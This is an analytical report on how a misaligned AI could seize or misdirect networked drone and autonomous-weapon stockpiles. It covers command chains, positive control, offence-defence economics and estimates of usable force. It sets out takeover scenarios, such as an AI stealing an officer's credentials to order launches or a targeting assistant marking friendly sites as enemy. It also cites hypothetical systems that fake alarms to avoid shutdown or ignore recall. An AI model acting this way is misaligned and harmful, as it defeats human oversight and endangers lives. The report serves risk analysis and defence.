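# Keeping stockpiles of drones and autonomous weapons from being taken over by a misaligned AI

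## What the risk is, and the terms needed to discuss it

Armed forces are buying drones in very large numbers, connecting them to shared command software, and letting computers do more of the flying and aiming. The risk is that an AI system with aims nobody intended gains control of such an arsenal, or uses part of it against its owner's wishes, before anyone can stop it. The subject draws on AI safety research, which is concerned that a capable AI may pursue the wrong goals, and on nuclear planners' decades of practice in keeping weapons usable by authorized people while preventing anyone else from using them.

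A *stockpile* is all the drones and autonomous weapons an owner holds, whether they are in a warehouse, on a truck or in the field. At any given moment, only the *usable force* matters, which is the part of the stockpile that somebody could launch, arm and direct without further human work. This includes an armed drone on a networked launcher, but not a crated drone whose warhead a soldier must still fit.

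### Drones and autonomous weapons

A remotely piloted drone is a vehicle that a person steers over a radio link, watching through its camera and deciding when it fires. It usually returns after its mission. A one-way attack drone carries its explosive into the target and is destroyed in the attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. "One-way" describes what happens to the airframe, and "autonomous" describes whether a person or the machine selects the target, so a drone can be both or neither.

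*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), a report for the think tank Center for a New American Security, uses weapons that destroy radars to separate the question of whether a weapon is reusable from whether it chooses its own targets. HARM is a single-use missile that homes in on a radar, and Scharre counts it as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target. Harpy is also single-use, but it loiters over a wide area and finds a radar for itself. The recoverable equivalents, drones that hunt radars and return, were hypothetical when he wrote. Scharre and Sayler (2016) point out that humans program and launch even an autonomous weapon, which is then free to choose among targets within preset limits.

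Scharre uses the three customary labels for degrees of human control. With a human *in the loop*, the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. With a human *on the loop*, it continues unless a supervisor stops it. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can watch and intervene in time. These labels are approximate, since a supervisor who needs ten seconds to understand what is going wrong has little control over a machine that acts in one second. Scharre also notes that the in-the-loop arrangement assumes the operator knows enough to make an informed decision. Without that knowledge, approval can be a formality.

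A current example is the Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, a 2026 explainer from an AI news site, a person selects the target and the drone can then carry out the rest of the attack alone, including the final strike. The explainer concludes that no weapon now in use is fully autonomous, but Scharre classifies Harpy as such. They disagree mostly because they define the term differently. Scharre counts a weapon as fully autonomous if it picks its own target, even from a class as narrow as radars. The stricter definition requires a machine that can rank and pursue many kinds of target over a long period. US policy does not depend on the distinction. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 permits both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, provided they allow "appropriate levels of human judgment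 over the use of force".

According to that explainer, humans often stay involved because the hardware is not yet good enough, but sometimes only because of a choice made in software. The second case matters for security because whoever controls the software can remove the human from the loop.

### How an order reaches a weapon

A *command network* carries orders from a commander to the weapons. It consists of people, software, radio links and cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers that prove where a message came from. Suppose a general wants forty one-way attack drones to strike an air-defence battery. The order's path below is a composite. Its middle steps follow the sequence for a US nuclear order in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026), which draws on a Strategic Command instruction released under freedom-of-information law. The last step follows Transformer's description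 of drones in Ukraine.

1. **Finding the target.** Software sifts images and radio intercepts and proposes the battery as a target. An analyst accepts or rejects the proposal.
2. **Deciding.** The general holds *release authority*, the entitlement to order weapons used, and approves the strike, quite possibly from a summary that software prepared.
3. **Planning.** A staff officer enters the order, and planning software assigns drones, routes and times.
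4. **Sending.** Software encodes the order, attaches proof of its origin and passes it along cables, radio links or satellites.
5. **Checking.** The launching unit decodes the message, validates it and authenticates it, which means confirming that it came from someone entitled to send it. Nuclear crews do this themselves. A drone unit may leave it to the software in its ground station.
6. **Arming and launching.** Soldiers ready the drones, and a person or a program gives the launch command. Some nuclear weapons need a further step here, because a *permissive action link*, a coded lock, keeps the weapon from arming until the crew enters the right code.
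7. **Flight and attack.** A small vision program on a cheap on-board computer judges whether the object ahead is the target, while remote servers may handle much of the rest. An operator may or may not confirm the strike.

If the drone loses contact during the flight, it turns back, lands, circles, or continues to the target, depending on what its programmers chose. This response is called its *lost-link behaviour*.

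Software handles an order to a drone at every stage, and at several stages a person only confirms what the software has proposed. An AI can therefore shape a strike from a remote computer. This became a public argument in 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply models to the Pentagon and offered to keep them in data centres, off the weapons themselves, as one safeguard against their use in autonomous weapons. Critics cited by Transformer replied that most of the decisions leading up to a strike run through remote computers anyway, and that those data centres can be part of networks in which drones relay for one another. Cutting the connection would stop a remote AI from sending new instructions, but each drone would still have its last orders and its lost-link behaviour, so the cut is reassuring only if both are harmless.

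### Misalignment, takeover and misdirection

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and lawful users did not intend. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which commanders task a system with reducing enemy presence and have it measure success by how little gunfire it detects. The system begins attacking construction sites and fireworks because they are loud. It has not malfunctioned, but it is pursuing the measure it was given instead of the commanders' goal.

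Two of Colijn and Podar's other scenarios come closer to loss of control. In one, a surveillance system behaves perfectly in testing, then raises false alarms in the field so that its operators won't shut it down for underperforming. In the other, a weapon told to "defend at all costs" treats a recall order as contrary to its mission and keeps fighting. Both are hypothetical, and Colijn and Podar assign no probability to either.

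All their cases concern the AI inside the weapon or sensor. An AI elsewhere in the command network could cause harm in two ways, and different safeguards apply to each.

In a *takeover*, an AI gains the power to command weapons that it was never authorised to command. For example, an AI agent that schedules repairs for a drone fleet might obtain the credentials of an officer who may order launches, and send launch orders in that officer's name. In *misdirection*, an AI with a legitimate role in the chain of command causes weapons to be used against their owner's intent. For example, a targeting assistant might list a friendly headquarters as an enemy post, and the officer on duty, having approved a hundred sound recommendations that week, might approve this one too. Better protection of credentials might stop the repair agent, but it would not stop the targeting assistant, because every signature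 on the resulting order would be genuine.

Both cases differ from an accident, because an AI that is pursuing a goal may adapt to its owner's countermeasures, while a drone with a coding error will keep making the same error whatever its owner does. They also differ from a human coup in which people use an obedient AI to seize power, which the research group Forethought has studied as an "AI-enabled coup". In that case the danger comes from the users, since the AI does what they want.

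### Positive control and the always/never dilemma

The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states the two things an owner wants from a weapon: a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and must never detonate in any other circumstances. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, follows the political scientist Peter Feaver in calling the conflict between these demands the *always/never dilemma*. Leaders can respond to an attack faster if they authorise junior commanders to launch in advance, but then fewer people can stop an unwanted launch. Close oversight slows the response, and an enemy may destroy the arsenal, or kill the people entitled to give the order, before the order goes out.

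The "always" half can be estimated by multiplying the chances of success at each step in the chain. Hayes gives the example of a missile that works 90 percent of the time and a crew with an 85 percent chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it. A valid order would then produce a launch about three times in four (0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765). Adding a check to guard against false orders also adds a step where a valid order can fail.

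America's Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, faced this problem in the 1950s. It wanted its aircraft in the air at the first warning of an attack, but the warning might be false. Under a procedure called "Fail Safe", crews would take off, fly to a set point, and turn for home unless they received the "go" word. In a 1958 paper published by the U.S. State Department, *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, the Air Force chief of staff reported that the word had reached 95 percent of the aircraft in tests. The drawback of the rule is that in a real war, the other 5 percent would have flown home with their bombs. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, even a crew that received the order had to confirm it with base and run several cross-checks.

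The command came to call this arrangement *positive control*, the rule that a weapon does nothing lethal unless an authenticated order arrives. On the bombers, compliance depended on the crew's integrity. Burr (2010) quotes a former B-52 pilot's recollection that no electronic interlock prevented a crew from arming and dropping its weapon. A drone has no crew, so its hardware and software have to enforce the rule.

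The nuclear literature also uses "positive control" in nearly the opposite sense. For Hayes, it is the assurance that weapons can always be used when ordered, while negative control is the prevention of unauthorised use. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want From the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, writes of adjusting the balance between the two. In that vocabulary, the order to turn back without a "go" word is a *negative* control. The Department of Defense uses the phrase more broadly. It wants weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control", which includes both kinds of control, and its *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) uses the term "use control" for both. The textbook *Security Engineering* describes another use. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered the military to get some 7,000 American nuclear weapons in other countries under positive control or bring them out, for fear that somebody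 might seize them or that a local commander might fire one without permission. From here on, this report uses the phrase in the bomber sense, in which an attack may not go ahead without an explicit order.

That rule has a military drawback for drones, because an enemy who jams the radio link can disarm any drone that is waiting for permission. Commanders therefore have good reason to want drones that keep operating after losing contact, but a recall order may never reach those drones.

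### The four claims

Put in full, the risk consists of four claims:

1. Large, networked stockpiles of drones and autonomous weapons exist.
2. Even brief possession of such a stockpile gives a decisive advantage.
3. A misaligned AI could gain command of one, by takeover or by misdirection.
4. The owner could not stop the weapons or recover them in time.

All four must hold. Writing C₁ to C₄ for the claims, the probability that they do is

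P = P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × P(C₃ | C₁, C₂) × P(C₄ | C₁, C₂, C₃),

where each term after the first takes the earlier claims as given. If every term were one half, the product would be about 6 percent. Those numbers only show the arithmetic. The conditions matter more, because an AI able enough to gain command of an arsenal would probably also be good at keeping it. Someone who guessed the four probabilities separately and multiplied them would therefore tend to get too low an answer.

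Transformer reports that weapons able to spot and pursue targets independently are in use in the war in Ukraine, that the United States and China are both developing autonomous drones, and that spending on autonomous weapons reached an estimated $18 billion in 2025. Whether possessing a stockpile of these weapons would be decisive is much less settled. It depends partly on whether drones are *offence-dominant*, meaning that attacking with them is cheaper or easier than defending against them. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* warns that small, stealthy systems and swarms create new possibilities for "disarming surprise attacks". In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) did not think autonomous weapons were likely to be a global catastrophic risk in the near term, given production capacity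 and cost. But they were considering catastrophes that kill at least a million people across several regions of the world, and a captured stockpile could decide who governs a country with far fewer deaths.

Scharre's 2016 report is the best early treatment of whether an owner could react in time. He rates a weapon by its *damage potential*, the harm it could do between the moment it starts to go wrong and the moment a person corrects it. This grows with the weapon's armament, speed, ammunition and range, and with the delay before anyone steps in. He then adds up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in operation, because identical software has identical flaws. He calls the extreme case "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side because of hacking, enemy trickery or malfunction.

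Scharre's main safeguard is a human in the loop, who may not prevent the first failure but can keep it from spreading. He was concerned with accidents and hostile humans, and he mentions artificial general intelligence, AI that could adapt to novel situations as people do, only in a footnote, where he says it might bring more serious problems. His safeguard works as long as the human is independent of the system that fails, but a misaligned AI in the command network may be the operator's source of information about what the weapons are doing.

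## Whether drone stockpiles favour the attacker

The second of the four claims was that even brief possession of a large stockpile gives a decisive advantage. This would be more plausible if drones made attacking easier than defending. Political scientists call the study of this question *offence-defence theory*, but they usually have in mind two armies, each behind its own lines. Some of the evidence that would reassure an army is therefore of little use to an owner whose own weapons are used against it.

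### What the offence-defence balance measures

The theory of the offence-defence balance goes back to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. As Garfinkel and Dafoe explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Jervis described two ways to measure the balance. One is how much a dollar spent on attack achieves compared with a dollar spent on defence. The other is how much a side gains by moving first. When attacking is easy, states have more reason to fear their neighbours and to strike first.

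Most later writers kept only the first measure. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. They would treat the advantage of striking first as a separate subject. Van Evera, another theorist of the balance, uses "offence-dominant" for periods when attack is easier than usual, because he observes that conquering is almost never easier than defending.

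Critics say the theory has no agreed definition of the balance and no way to measure it. Part of the problem is that people call weapons "offensive" or "defensive" in themselves. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that a balance exists only relative to an objective, a form of conflict and a set of actors. The same one-way attack drone can help an invader by burning a fuel depot far behind the front, or help the defender by hitting an advancing armoured column. Van Evera adds that diplomacy and politics also affect the balance. Governments have misjudged the balance badly, most famously before 1914, when they failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire had strengthened the defence.

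### The cost-exchange ratio

For air defence there is a simple version of the first measure. The *cost-exchange ratio* is what the defender spends per drone stopped, divided by what the attacker spends per drone:

R = c / (p × a),

where c is the price of one interceptor, p is the chance that it destroys its target, and a is the price of the attacking drone. If R is above 1, the defender spends more than the attacker on each exchange.

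The Shahed, an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that Russia builds and launches at Ukrainian cities, is the usual example of a drone that costs far less than a missile that can shoot it down. Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) lists the Shahed at as little as $35,000 and a Patriot missile at over $3 million. More recently, Ukraine has used small drones that chase the Shahed and ram it or explode beside it. These interceptors cost $3,000 to $5,000, and President Zelenskyy put their average success rate at over 60 percent.

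His figure may be generous. The same article reports about 6,300 interceptor sorties in February 2026 and just over 1,500 Russian drones destroyed, a success rate of about 24 percent per sortie. The table gives R at both rates, and also for the Molniya, a much cheaper drone that Russia uses near the front. A basic Molniya cost about $1,500 in May 2026, according to an estimate in Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026).

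| Attacking drone | Defender's weapon | Cost per drone stopped | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed, $35,000 | Patriot, assuming it never misses | $3 million | 86 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | Interceptor drone, 60% success | $5,000–8,300 | 0.14–0.24 |
| Shahed, $35,000 | Interceptor drone, 24% success | $12,600–21,000 | 0.36–0.60 |
| Molniya, $1,500 | Interceptor drone, 60% success | $5,000–8,300 | 3.3–5.6 |

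The 24 percent row is pessimistic because it is calculated as if every sortie used up an interceptor. Decoys raise the defender's costs, since about a third of the aircraft in a mass Russian attack are foam-and-plywood dummies. But even if the dummies cost Russia nothing and Ukraine spent as much on each as on a real Shahed, the ratio in that row would rise only to between 0.54 and 0.90. Ukraine would therefore still spend less on stopping Shaheds with cheap interceptors than Russia spends on launching them. Using the same interceptors against Molniyas would cost the defender more than the attacker, so the defender needs jamming, guns or something cheaper still.

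The ratio ignores the cost of radars and crews, and the value of what the drone would have hit. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, instead calculates Russia's cost per target struck, though it warns that nobody outside Russia knows a Shahed's true price. As a rough illustration, if the defence stops 89 percent of $35,000 drones, the attacker spends about $320,000 for each one that gets through.

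Supply also matters more than price when the fighting is short. Just Security reports that Lockheed Martin built about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in a year, while Ukraine fired about 700 in four winter months. A rich country could afford R = 86 for a week and still run out of missiles.

### How the balance changes with scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe examine what happens when an attacker and a defender increase their spending by the same proportion. In their models, this usually changes the attacker's expected success, although intuition suggests it would not. They describe a conflict with a *contest success function*, which calculates the attacker's expected success from both sides' investments.

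In their model of a ground invasion, the front has ten points where an attack might come. At most one unit of force fits at each point, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength there to break through. The defender doesn't know where the blow will fall and spreads its force evenly. The attacker packs as much as it can into a few points. If both sides have x units, where x is a whole number no greater than five, the force that breaks through works out as

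S = x × (1 − x/5).

| Force on each side | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

As both sides add forces, the attacker benefits at first because it can still find thinly defended points, but the defender benefits once it has enough forces to hold every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. It occurs only if the defence wins wherever it is at full strength and there are few enough points for the defender to fully defend them all.

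Missile defence probably fails the second condition. In a standard model they borrow, the expected number of hits is

S = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A),

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor works, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits. With one interceptor per missile, P = 0.6 and Q = 1, 40 percent get through. That means 4 hits from 10 missiles and 400 from 1,000. The proportion stays the same while the damage grows, so scaling up favours the attacker throughout. Adding interceptors without limit might not help, because they would get in one another's way.

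A drone swarm attacking a ship or a base resembles the missile case, but Garfinkel and Dafoe see one difference. Defending drones could hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn, so they might fill the sky around a target in a way that missiles can't. They call it "plausible but far from certain" that swarm defence would eventually favour the defender. Their argument is less relevant if guns or other weapons do most of the defending.

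Until a defender reaches that point, swarms work by *saturation*, which means sending more drones than the defence can engage in the time available. Suppose a base can make 40 interception attempts before a raid arrives, each with a 60 percent chance of success. It will stop 24 drones on average, so 26 will get through from a raid of 50 and 76 from a raid of 100. Doubling the raid nearly triples the number that get through. The limit can also be something other than interceptors, such as radar, which a Ukrainian drone commander told Air Force Times was the main thing holding his crews back.

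### Counter-drone results in 2025 and 2026

The war in Ukraine has tested these ideas at a scale that was speculative in 2019. According to CSIS's *Drone Saturation*, Russia increased its Shahed launches from about 200 a week in September 2024 to more than a thousand, accepting losses often above 75 percent to wear down the defences. Ukraine's interception rate fell during 2025, but Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports a recovery from 80.2 percent in December to 90 percent in March. Interceptor drones were a large part of the change. Ukraine built 100,000 of them in 2025, and by April 2026 one model, the P1-Sun, had brought down more than 3,000 Shaheds that year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026).

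Russia responded with jet-powered Shaheds. In February The Economist described them as faster than any interceptor then in use, according to DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026). By the end of September, Ukraine's air force claimed to have shot down or jammed a record 84 percent of them, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). The rate for October as a whole was lower, at 66 percent, compared with 89 percent for conventional Shaheds, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026).

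The most recent full week, 22 to 28 November, falls between the two. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports that Ukraine stopped 871 of 1,126 jet-powered drones, or 77 percent, and 91 percent of the other drones. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 255 jet-powered drones and roughly 70 others got through. So more drones, decoys included, now get through in a week than Russia launched in a week in September 2024.

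Ukraine claims to have stopped about 91 percent of Lancet and Molniya drones near the front between 29 October and 4 November (7,225 of 7,947). Libertad Digital points out that this covers only seven days and that Ukraine did not say which weapons stopped the drones. All these figures come from Ukraine, which has a wartime interest in looking capable.

Still, it is fairly clear that defence against ordinary attack drones has become effective and affordable, unlike defence against ballistic missiles. NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) gives that figure for September to November. The drone figures show a defence recovering over months under a much heavier attack, with crews who had years of practice. They don't prove Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling argument, because the weapons changed along with the quantities.

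### Are drones a revolution?

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones had not shifted the advantage towards the attacker. They describe air warfare as a contest between hiding and finding, in which drones are as vulnerable as other aircraft to radar, jamming and missiles. For example, Turkish drones did great damage around the Syrian city of Idlib in early 2020, partly because Turkey could locate Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones. When the Syrian army went back to using paper instead of phones, Turkey's advantage shrank abruptly.

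Those who argue that drones favour the attacker often cite Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020. Calcara and colleagues reply that Armenia had mostly obsolete air defences, placed them too far forward, and moved troops in the open by daylight. They say their evidence is not definitive, and it covers large drones that fly for many hours at medium altitude, not the cheap, expendable drones that now fill stockpiles.

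Evidence from Ukraine's front line supports their conclusion about attack, but suggests that they underestimated how much drones matter. The commander quoted by Air Force Times credits strike drones with 60 to 70 percent of confirmed hits on Russian equipment and personnel, and Ukraine is building a zone 15 kilometres deep in which drones attack whatever moves. As a result, Russia has advanced slowly. Seth Jones and Riley McCabe estimated in *Russia's Battlefield Woes in Ukraine* (2025) that Russian troops had advanced only about 50 metres a day in the Kharkiv region.

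The best evidence that drone stockpiles favour the attacker is Ukraine's raid of 1 June 2025, which attacked several Russian air bases with small drones smuggled into Russia in trucks. Ukraine said it used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. American officials gave Reuters a lower estimate of up to 20 aircraft hit, about 10 of them destroyed. Even on that estimate, a small number of cheap drones destroyed bombers of types that Russia no longer builds. The drones took off close to the parked aircraft, so they never had to cross the front or Russia's air defences.

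In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of unconventional weapons, classes armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they could kill many people and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. The interception figures are a reason not to treat swarms like nuclear weapons, since a defender can stop most of a swarm and survive the rest. But those figures come from a country that has spent years preparing for drones. A swarm attacking an unwarned city with no interceptors might kill as many people as Kallenborn envisions, and that is closer to what a seized stockpile could do.

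### When the weapons start inside the defences

A state arranges its radars and interceptors to stop attacks from outside, and its own drones sit behind them, often near bases and headquarters. If a misaligned AI took command of those drones, they would already be inside the state's defences and often close to likely targets. Ukraine had to truck its drones into Russia to get them that close to Russian air bases.

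Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model illustrates the difference. With five units on each side and ten points to guard, nothing breaks through. If the owner must also guard ten points in its interior, spreading the same five units over all twenty, the attacker can get 2.5 units through, half its force. If the owner left the interior unguarded, all five would get through. The weapons and numbers are the same in each case. The model understates the danger to the owner, because it treats the two forces as separate, whereas a seizure takes weapons away from the owner as it arms the usurper.

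Even rich countries have thin defences against drones at home. In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to speed up approval of counter-drone equipment for bases and critical infrastructure inside the United States. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that radio-frequency permissions and lengthy safety reviews had slowed approval, and that he wanted one kind of security approval to take days or weeks instead of months. The Pentagon is asking for far more money for both drones and counter-drone weapons in fiscal 2027 (DefenseScoop, *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, 2026), but the two could end up on the same networks.

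The best defence against cheap drones is now other drones, which are also part of the stockpile. Ukraine's interceptor pilots rely on radar tracks and a shared battlefield management system to guide their drones to the right area. When SpaceX cut off Russia's contraband Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026, Ukrainian feeds also went down, and parts of the front could not intercept anything. An AI that controlled a shared command network might be able to withhold those feeds or launch the interceptors at the wrong targets.

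The cost-exchange ratio also does not restrain a misaligned AI that has taken over a stockpile, because the AI has paid nothing for the drones. The ratio works as a restraint only when attackers buy their own drones and will tire of losing them.

The owner of a stockpile also gets no warning of a takeover. Armenia suffered because its soldiers were bunched together in the open, and most armed forces are similarly exposed in peacetime, with aircraft parked in rows and staff in known buildings. The gain from moving first, Jervis's second measure, may therefore be large even where his first measure favours the defence. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, mention a related danger in passing: autonomous forces that replace soldiers threaten a country's internal stability unless it guards them against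 tyrannical use or sabotage.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would be enough to take over a country. One-way drones can be used only once, and the rest need batteries, ammunition and repairs from people who may refuse to help. The owner would still have soldiers, police, crewed aircraft and any drones outside the captured network. Calcara and colleagues found that drones had not eliminated close combat in any of their three wars, and a usurper that wants to rule must eventually hold ground or frighten people into obeying. Although the bomber raid surprised Russia, it did not make Russia stop fighting. The raid was also small, and Ukraine aimed it at aircraft, not at the people and communications Russia needed to respond.

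The owner's position improves after the first few hours, as soldiers disperse, switch off radios and bring guns and jammers home. Suppose, for illustration, that a usurper has 1,000 drones and launches 500 before the owner reacts. If all of those get through and the owner then stops 80 percent of the rest, 600 get through in total. If the usurper could launch only 50 before the owner reacted, the total would be 240. A seized stockpile is most dangerous where a large part of it can fly at once and the owner's surviving forces need the same network to fight back. If either condition is missing, the usurper could still do terrible damage but would probably lose.

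## Counting how much of a stockpile could be turned on its owner

Governments do not publish how many of their drones could fly at once. They announce how much money they want for drones, how many they have ordered and, less often, how many have arrived. In the United States, these figures differ widely.

### American purchases

In December 2025 the Pentagon asked industry to build small one-way attack drones for a programme called Drone Dominance, which has four rounds of competition, with orders placed after each. According to *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025), the Pentagon plans to order 30,000 drones at $5,000 each in the first round and 150,000 at $2,300 each in the last. The total would be about 340,000 drones in two years, for $1 billion. They are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which weigh less than 20 pounds and are steered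 by a pilot watching video from the drone's own camera.

The plan had shrunk by February 2026, when the officials in charge, West and Metz, told senators that they intended to buy over 200,000 drones by January 2028 (*The American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026). Actual orders have been smaller still. When Roblin checked the programme's tracking site in August, eleven companies had delivered about 60 percent of the first order, and some of those drones were awaiting inspection (*Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, 2026). He blames a shortage of parts, since American law bars the military from using the cheap Chinese components found in Ukrainian and Russian drones.

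| Drone Dominance | Date | Drones |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, all four rounds | December 2025 | about 340,000 |
| Revised intention | February 2026 | over 200,000 |
| First round, ordered | August 2026 | 22,320 |
| First round, delivered | August 2026 | 13,440 |
| Second round, planned purchase | September 2026 | about 60,000 |

The second-round figure comes from *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). Defense Daily's *Perennial Autonomy, Neros Take Top Spots In Drone Dominance Gauntlet II Competitions* lists that round at $300 million, which is still $5,000 a drone.

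The table leaves out drones that units get by other routes. Perennial Autonomy, one of the manufacturers, has sent considerable numbers straight to units, according to Roblin, and holds a separate $500 million contract. The Army said in September that it had fielded 10,000 small attack drones and was fielding 30,000 more (MeriTalk, *Army Moves to Equip Every Squad With Small Drones*). Roblin probably also counted some of those. A reasonable guess for the American stock of small attack drones at the end of 2026 is therefore some tens of thousands, well short of 300,000.

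The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) handles larger one-way attack drones. One of them, LUCAS, is a copy of the Shahed. American forces first used LUCAS in combat in early 2026, against Iran. In April the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* reports that only $1 billion of that was in the regular budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority.

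Congress never advanced that package, as UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027* reports. In December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acknowledged that it would probably not pass, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. Senators instead proposed an additional $3 billion for DAWG in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, but Congress had not passed that bill either by early December. If DAWG spent all $3 billion on drones at the Shahed's price of $35,000, it could buy about 86,000.

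Congress has granted much less. A 2025 law set aside $2.5 billion for small drones, and just over $1 billion of that went to Drone Dominance, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee said at the hearing *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026). The Pentagon has also been slow to spend. Almost a year after the law passed, it had committed only half of the defence money in it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Still, the Pentagon seems intent on buying drones. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it might give up some traditional weapons to pay for drones if the extra money did not come.

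### One command and shared software

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026), a four-star officer will lead it, and it will be the first new command since Space Command in 2019. The Pentagon wants to establish it by October 2027, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress as doubtful.

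A new headquarters could put more drones on the same software, though it adds no drones itself. Defense One attributes the failure of Replicator, an earlier Pentagon drone programme, partly to a lack of software that could command large swarms of different drones. DAWG has made such software a priority. Shield AI, a defence company, is fitting its Hivemind autopilot to LUCAS, and the longer-term aim is a program that technicians can load onto any cheap airframe. If that works, the number of drones an intruder could reach from one place might grow much faster than the number the Pentagon buys.

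### Ukraine, Russia and China

For the countries with the most drones, production figures are vague and stock figures are missing. Roblin writes that Ukraine and Russia build "many millions" of FPV drones a year. Owen West, one of the two Drone Dominance officials, told the Senate hearing that America's adversaries pay about $500 for the kind of small drone that had cost the United States $30,000 or $40,000.

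Both countries also use up drones very quickly, and neither government publishes what remains in store. A rough estimate is possible if production and use are about equal, because

number held = drones built per day × average days between factory and use.

Suppose a country at war builds 3 million drones a year. It holds about 170,000 at any time if the average drone is stored for three weeks before use, and 750,000 if the average is three months. A peacetime buyer like the United States uses up very few drones, so almost all of them stay in the stockpile until they wear out or become obsolete. The United States could therefore end up with as large a stockpile as a warring country while building a small fraction as many drones each year. The warring country's drones would be much closer to ready, though, because soldiers are about to fly them.

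China's stockpile is the hardest to assess. The chairman of the Senate hearing said that Chinese companies had captured more than 90 percent of the world market for non-military small drones. That share indicates how many weapons China could build or supply parts for, but not how many the Chinese army has in its depots.

### From drones held to usable force

To estimate the usable force that threatens the owner, start with the number held and remove the drones that fail each condition in turn:

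U = N × a × w × n × r,

where N is the number held, a is the share that are assembled and charged, w is the share of those with a warhead fitted, n is the share of those that the command network can reach, and r is the share of those within range of a target that matters.

The table gives estimates of how many of 300,000 drones could be turned on their owner if most are stored in crates, and how many if they are kept in launch containers, ready to fire. All the percentages are assumptions, since no armed force publishes the real figures.

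| | Mostly crated | Ready-to-fire containers |
|---|---|---|
| Held | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Assembled and charged | 10% → 30,000 | 90% → 270,000 |
| Warhead fitted | 20% → 6,000 | 90% → 243,000 |
| Reachable by the network | 50% → 3,000 | 90% → 218,700 |
| Within range | 30% → 900 | 50% → 109,350 |

The same purchase gives a usable force of 900 in one case and about 109,000 in the other, more than 120 times as many. Assembly and warheads alone account for a factor of about 40 (9 × 4.5). If the network and range shares were equal, an owner who kept drones in crates would need to buy about 12 million to have as many ready as an owner with 300,000 in containers. How an army stores its drones can therefore affect its usable force far more than how many it buys, and storage is cheaper to change.

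Each share must be a share of the drones that passed the previous step. The shares usually rise together, since a unit on alert will have charged its drones, fitted their warheads and connected them to the network. Suppose that in a stockpile of 300,000 drones, 10 percent are charged, 10 percent are armed and 10 percent are connected. Multiplying these shares gives 300 drones, but if the same drones are charged, armed and connected, the right number is 30,000.

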